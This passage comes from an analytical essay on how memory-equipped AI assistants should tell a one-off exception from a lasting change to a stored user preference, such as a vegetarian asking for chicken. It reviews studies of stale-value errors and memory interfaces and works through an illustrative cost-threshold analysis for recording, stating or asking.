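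Some of those answers may be reasonable, because a user who mentions an old preference without comment might be returning to it. The researchers therefore marked the mention as historical, as in "that was my earlier choice", and the rate of answers giving the old value fell to 25.5%. In a separate test with identical messages, moving a historical mention closer to the question increased the rate from 14.8% to 36.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o never gave an old value.

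Even when the model gave an old value, a simple classifier that read its internal state assigned an average probability of 84.8% to the current one, which suggests that the model hadn't simply lost the update. Guo and colleagues trace the problem to attention, which determines how much a model draws on each part of the text. In their simplified mathematical model, the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. If a user has had three earlier diets and all four values get equal attention, the chance of copying the current diet is only 25%. This could be a problem for someone who gives up poultry and returns to it several times.

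Stronger models fail only in harder cases. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly in a test with 256 old values. But in operational logs with 2,048 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when they received a summary of the current state. A meal planner's history is far simpler, but the result is another reason to rewrite an amended entry instead of leaving the model to reconstruct it from old messages.

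A bias towards old values would help a model after an exception, when the older value is the correct one. The model would correctly return to meatless suggestions after "just this once", but it would also return to them after "from now on", when it shouldn't. Researchers would have to test both cases to find out whether the model can tell them apart.

### What simulated users and model judges can't show

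In a simulation, the researchers decide in advance how long a change is meant to last. The test can show whether an assistant recovers the scripted intention, but not whether real people who write the same words have that intention. This matters little when a request includes "from now on", but when a request doesn't say how long the change should last, what real users intend is exactly what needs to be found out, and a simulation would only reproduce the researchers' assumption.

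Simulated users are also unusually consistent. In MemPABench, the model that plays the user receives the current preferences throughout. In a sample of sessions, two annotators found that its reactions conveyed the preference 99.3% of the time. A real user may forget the entry about meat, tolerate a bad suggestion because they are busy, or not know whether they want chicken again next week.

A model can check whether a list of dinners contains chicken, but not whether the user would have welcomed chicken. *Remembered as Brief* has a related problem, because GPT-6 Luna played a user who had to make a plan from the assistant's answers. Its plans were rarely worse when the answers omitted critical points. Luna could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, but a person asking about running a generator in a garage might not be able to.

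Assumptions that models share are harder to detect. In PairPref, one model wrote the situations, and another helped check them and judged the written answers. Two people agreed almost perfectly about when the preference applied in 200 pairs, but they assessed a revised sample, not the collection that the models answered. If models tend to read requests as more lasting than people do, a test that models write and score could miss this tendency.

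### An experiment that varies the marker

None of these six studies gives models the same contradictory request in three versions, one with "just this once", one with "from now on" and one with no marker, and then tests how the models handle later requests. One test of TellOnce varied the wording but scored only what the system stored. TEPA and PersonaMem-v3 infer changes from feedback or behaviour. The following experiment would fill the gap.

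**Conditions.** The researchers would write 60 settings about matters such as food, spending, tone and confirmations, each with a request that contradicts it. Every request would appear in three versions that differ only in the marker. Two reference conditions would show how the model behaves when nothing is in doubt:

| Condition | What the user writes | Correct dinner suggestions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
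| Exception | "Give me a roast chicken recipe, just this once" | No meat |
| Amendment | "Give me a roast chicken recipe; from now on I eat poultry" | Poultry allowed, but no other meat |
| Unmarked | "Give me a roast chicken recipe" | Depends on what people mean |
| Original profile | "Give me a lentil soup recipe" | No meat |
| Edited profile | "Give me a lentil soup recipe", with a profile that already allows poultry | Poultry allowed, but no other meat |

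To test the effect of delay, the user would ask for ten dinner ideas immediately after the recipe, after 20 unrelated messages, or in a new conversation after any memory process had run. The first two delays would test how the model uses the conversation, and the third would test what the software has saved. With five repetitions, the three main conditions would require 2,700 conversations per model (60 × 3 × 3 × 5).

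**Measures.** The experiment should score each ability separately:

- To test the reading of scope, the researchers would copy the conversation after the request and ask the model in the copy how long the request applies. The original conversation would continue without that question, which might otherwise influence later answers.
- To test departure, they would check whether the model gave the user the recipe without adding bacon or substituting tofu.
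- To test restoring and updating, they would check the later dinner ideas for poultry and for other meat, and compare the stored profile before and after.

The main score would be the share of dinner lists that include poultry after "from now on" minus the share after "just this once". An assistant that always restores the old rule or always changes it would score zero. An assistant that may suggest poultry won't do so every time, so the edited-profile condition shows the highest score to expect. If poultry appears on 80% of lists in that condition, the highest score to expect would be 80 points.

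Comparing the measures would also show where a failure occurred. If a model describes the chicken as an exception for one meal but later suggests it again, it has correctly identified the exception's scope but failed to restore the original setting. If the stored profile has also changed, the memory process is at least partly at fault.

**Human judgments.** In the unmarked condition, the wording doesn't settle what the user meant, so people have to judge. A panel could read each profile and request and decide whether the user meant an exception, a suspension, an amendment or a case that the setting never covered, or answer "can't tell". If 70% of the panel chose an exception, the researchers would know how most readers understand the request, but not necessarily what the user meant, because the panel would be guessing from the same words as the assistant.

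The people who write the requests are a better source. Volunteers could use an assistant with their own settings for two months. When one of them contradicted a setting, researchers would ask that evening how long the volunteer had meant the change to last, then ask again a month later. Asking immediately would draw attention to the rule and might teach volunteers to add markers. The second answer would identify people who meant to eat chicken once and then kept eating it.

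This part of the study would also measure how often people mark their exceptions and how often they mark their lasting changes, figures that the earlier argument about silence lacked. The researchers should report both rates separately for each kind of setting, because people may be more careful to write "just this once" about a spending limit than about dinner.

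## Which mistake costs more

An assistant that could estimate exactly how likely a lasting change is would still need to know how much each mistake would harm the user. A 60% chance that the user now eats poultry might justify changing the entry if a wrong change would be a small nuisance, but not if it would mean offering a committed vegetarian meat for a month.

### A threshold for amending a setting

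Let p be the probability that the user wants a lasting change. Let A be the loss from amending the setting when the user wanted only an exception, and let E be the loss from making only an exception when the user wanted a lasting change. A correct decision has a loss of zero.

If the assistant amends the setting, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it leaves the setting alone, the expected cost is pE. Amending is cheaper when (1 − p)A < pE. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + E), so the assistant should amend only if

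p > A / (A + E)

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derived a threshold of this kind for LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated whether they wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the program acts or doesn't, and the person wants it to or doesn't), then found how probable it must be that the person wants the program to act for acting and not acting to be equally good. A and E are differences between the four values.

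The values of A and E for the chicken request are illustrative. Suppose the user wanted chicken once, but the assistant drops the rule. The user gets five unwanted meat suggestions before noticing, at 4 units each, so A = 20. If the user has started eating poultry and the assistant keeps the rule, they have to repeat the request twice, at 3 units each, so E = 6. The threshold is 20 ÷ 26, or about 0.77. In the earlier calculation, one request for meat gave a probability of 0.40 and two in a row gave 0.80, so the assistant should wait for the second request before dropping the rule.

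If the user notices after one suggestion, A falls to 4 and the threshold to 0.40. The threshold also falls if the user is slow to notice the opposite mistake. If someone asks for poultry ten times before thinking to say "from now on," E is 30 and the threshold is 0.40, even with A still at 20.

A system with a fixed threshold relies on the same judgement without stating how bad each mistake is. The threshold of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues use in Jarvis would imply that a wrong entry is four times as bad as a missed one, whatever the entry is about. This comparison is loose, because a user's values can change without the explicit statement that Jarvis looks for. LookOut let people set the thresholds or the underlying values. An assistant could let users do this for each entry, so they could protect the rule about meat more strongly than a preference for short answers.

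### What each view assumes about the costs

Each of the four views is reasonable under some assumptions about how soon users notice a mistake, how often they make each kind of request and how easily they can undo the damage.

| View | Visibility | Frequency | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest instruction replaces the earlier one | Users soon notice a missing setting | Lasting changes are common | Users can easily restore the whole setting |
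| An unmarked request is an exception | Users soon notice an outdated setting | Exceptions are more common | Saying "from now on" is easier than recovering a lost rule |
| Only a deliberate edit changes the profile | Users know about the profile and can find it | Lasting changes are rare enough to edit by hand | Wrong amendments do harm that is hard to undo |
| Repeated exceptions add up to a change | Users may never notice an outdated setting | Requests are frequent enough to form a pattern | Waiting for the pattern does little harm |

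The deliberate-edit view requires the most extreme assumption about how much worse one mistake is than the other. If "from now on I eat poultry" makes a lasting change 99% likely, leaving the entry alone is better only if A is at least 99 times E, which is hard to believe about a recipe. The view is easier to defend on other grounds, such as a user's wish to bind themselves, or by making the edit so easy that E is close to zero.

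The costs also depend on the setting. The next table, again with illustrative numbers, keeps E at 6 and varies only the cost of a wrong amendment.

| Setting | Cost of wrongly amending it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tone: "Keep answers short" | One long answer at 2 units = 2 | 0.25 |
| Diet: "I don't much like meat" | Five suggestions at 1 unit = 5 | 0.45 |
| Moral commitment: "I don't eat meat, for ethical reasons" | Five suggestions at 4 units = 20 | 0.77 |

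For tone, the latest-instruction view is right that mistakes are easy to see and reverse. Its assumption about how often a new instruction signals a lasting change is doubtful, because people who like short answers still want a detailed one now and then. The threshold for treating a request as a lasting change is low, but a single request for detail is also unlikely to signal one.

The repeated-exceptions view works better for a diet based on taste. People eat dinner often enough for exceptions to form a pattern, their tastes change over time, and they can easily ignore an unwanted suggestion in the meantime.

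The assumption that mistakes are reversible is much less plausible for a moral commitment. The user can restore the entry but cannot undo a meal they accepted when they were tired. It makes most sense here to treat an unmarked request as an exception, or to require a deliberate edit if the user finds the rule hard to keep. For such a user, even two requests in a row may not reach the 0.77 threshold.

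### Do people notice a wrong entry?

The figure of five suggestions in the example is a guess, and the available studies don't contain a better one. They do show how closely people watch what an assistant stores.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data, and found no request to remember behind 96% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 95% of 7,051 memory updates. However, Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". "From now on I eat poultry" contains none of these, so they would have counted the resulting entry as ChatGPT's initiative. The 96% measures how rarely people mention memory, and users probably welcomed some of those entries.

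Users often don't know what to check. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) admitted that they didn't understand how memory worked, and one was unsure whether it existed. For *MemoSync* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. Ten typically checked the agent's memory only after a result had gone wrong, and one opened the memory list during the interview and found more than a thousand lines.

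This habit makes an unwanted chicken dish easier to catch than a missing one, but a user who notices the chicken may still not find the cause. Eleven of the 12 developers couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular memory. One complained that a reply broke his rules, got an apology, and then saw the same mistake again. A vegetarian might similarly reject one chicken curry after another without realising that the assistant no longer has the rule.

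People miss conflicts even when they are looking for them. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), 12 participants added new information to lists of 30 items, including an assistant's memory of a user, and had to change whatever conflicted with it. When they used Canvas, ChatGPT's document editor, it failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of those they accepted the result without checking further.

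#### When the assistant shows its changes

Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 132 people built two web applications with a coding agent over four sessions. One group had automatic memory, another shared a text file with the agent, and the third used MemoSync, a system that proposes each change to memory and waits for approval.

| | Automatic memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
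| Times each person looked at the memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times each person approved or changed something | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 25.3 |
| How well the stored content matched what they wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |

MemoSync's counts are high partly because it showed people proposals and counted each approval. Its better match is more informative, but that result comes from participants' own ratings of the entries that existed, so it leaves out anything the agent failed to store.

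The result for the shared file counts somewhat against the deliberate-edit view. Participants could open and edit the file whenever they liked, but they hardly ever did, and its contents matched their wishes least. The agent could also write to the file, so the result isn't a pure test of the view.

MemoSync also labelled each entry as applying to one session, one project or all the user's work. The label matched what the participant wanted for only about 76% of entries, and the advantage over automatic memory wasn't statistically significant. People can evidently approve an entry's content and still end up with the wrong scope, which is what separates an exception from an amendment.

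#### Whether a correction works

Noticing a mistake helps only if the user can correct it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. Some discovered only later that the assistant had kept the information. Others couldn't find the controls, did nothing because they didn't know what would work, or deleted the information and still doubted that it was gone. The researchers recruited people with such experiences, so the incidents can't show how common these problems are.

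Where the user makes the correction also matters. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied personal agents that carry claims from one conversation into their saved notes. Correcting the notes prevented later failures better than retracting the claims in conversation. Two turns of explicit correction reduced failures from 35.3% to 29.9% with one agent program and from 36.5% to 30.9% with another, although about three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. Saying "I still don't eat meat" may therefore work less well than saying "Put my rule about meat back in the profile", and an estimate of harm that assumes one complaint will fix the mistake could be too low.

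### Recording, stating or asking

An assistant can lower the cost of both mistakes without becoming any better at guessing.

- **Recording** means saving the chicken request, with its date, while leaving the setting as it is.
- **Stating** means adding the assistant's interpretation to its answer, as in "I've kept your no-meat setting for next time".
- **Asking** means waiting for the user to decide what should happen to the setting.

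To compare them, keep A at 20 and E at 6. Suppose it costs the user 2 units to answer a question or to correct a mistake after reading a note. Suppose also that half of users read the note, and that the rest bear the full cost of any mistake. The expected costs are then:

| What the assistant does | After one request (p = 0.40) | After two in a row (p = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the setting silently | 2.4 | 4.8 |
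| Amends it silently | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Keeps it and says so | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Amends it and says so | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Asks | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With these numbers, the assistant should keep the setting and say so after the first request, then ask after the second.

**Recording** has no row because it doesn't change the consequences of the present decision, but the second column depends on it. An assistant that forgot Monday's chicken request would treat Thursday's as the first and never get past 0.40. However, the user may not want the record kept. The information people told Xu and colleagues they wanted forgotten included ideological beliefs and negative views of themselves, and a dated list of lapses from a moral commitment could reveal both. An assistant could delete the record after a few months, or as soon as the user confirms the rule.

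Stating is better than asking after one request if more than a quarter of users read the note. The share who would is unknown. In a week-long trial of MemoSync with nine developers, one left the agent working while he wrote a paper and returned to a notice that it had broken a stored rule. He said he would have missed the violation in his usual workflow. But MemoSync is built around such notices, and users might soon stop noticing the same sentence under every recipe.

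A note also has to be true. Jarvis waits for the software to confirm a change before telling the user that it has saved something, and a meal planner should do the same before it says it has kept a rule.

**Asking** removes the guesswork, provided the user knows the answer, but it interrupts everyone who wanted only a recipe. Horvitz showed that the option to ask replaces the single threshold with two. The assistant should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. If Q is the burden of a question, the thresholds are Q ÷ E and 1 − Q ÷ A. For the moral commitment, with Q = 2, they are 0.33 and 0.90. If the user would notice a wrong amendment after one suggestion, so that A = 4, the upper threshold falls to 0.50. With A still at 4, raising Q to 3 eliminates the range, and the assistant should never ask. These ranges assume that the assistant would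 otherwise decide silently. They would be narrower if it left a note that people read.

People seem to tolerate questions better than this arithmetic might suggest. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered an assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and reported less need to double-check the result, but they didn't trust the assistant significantly more or find its answers significantly more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that MemoSync's users didn't report a higher workload despite the extra approvals. There is a similar result from medicine. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), a fully automatic version interrupted people less but scored 3.22 for satisfaction, compared with 4.06 and 4.31 for the other two versions.

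That tolerance has limits. Developers in the week-long trial wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions and for preferences they had already made explicit. One thought the system should just store his variable-naming preference once he had stated it. A participant in the *Semantic Commit* study called the required confirmation "overkill" when there were few conflicts. By the same reasoning, an assistant told "from now on I eat poultry" should respond with a note at most. It should save its questions for requests that don't say whether they are exceptions or lasting changes but have begun to form a pattern.

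None of these studies compares a silent decision, a note and a question for the same unmarked request, or follows people long enough to see when they stop reading the notes. They also don't measure how much an unwanted meat suggestion bothers someone with an ethical objection. The two-month study proposed earlier could provide some of this data. With volunteers' consent, researchers could wrongly amend one entry in each person's profile and leave another out of date after a real change, then count the suggestions each error produces before the person objects. Those counts would replace the five suggestions and two repeated requests in the example, though the volunteers would still have to say how much each one bothered them.
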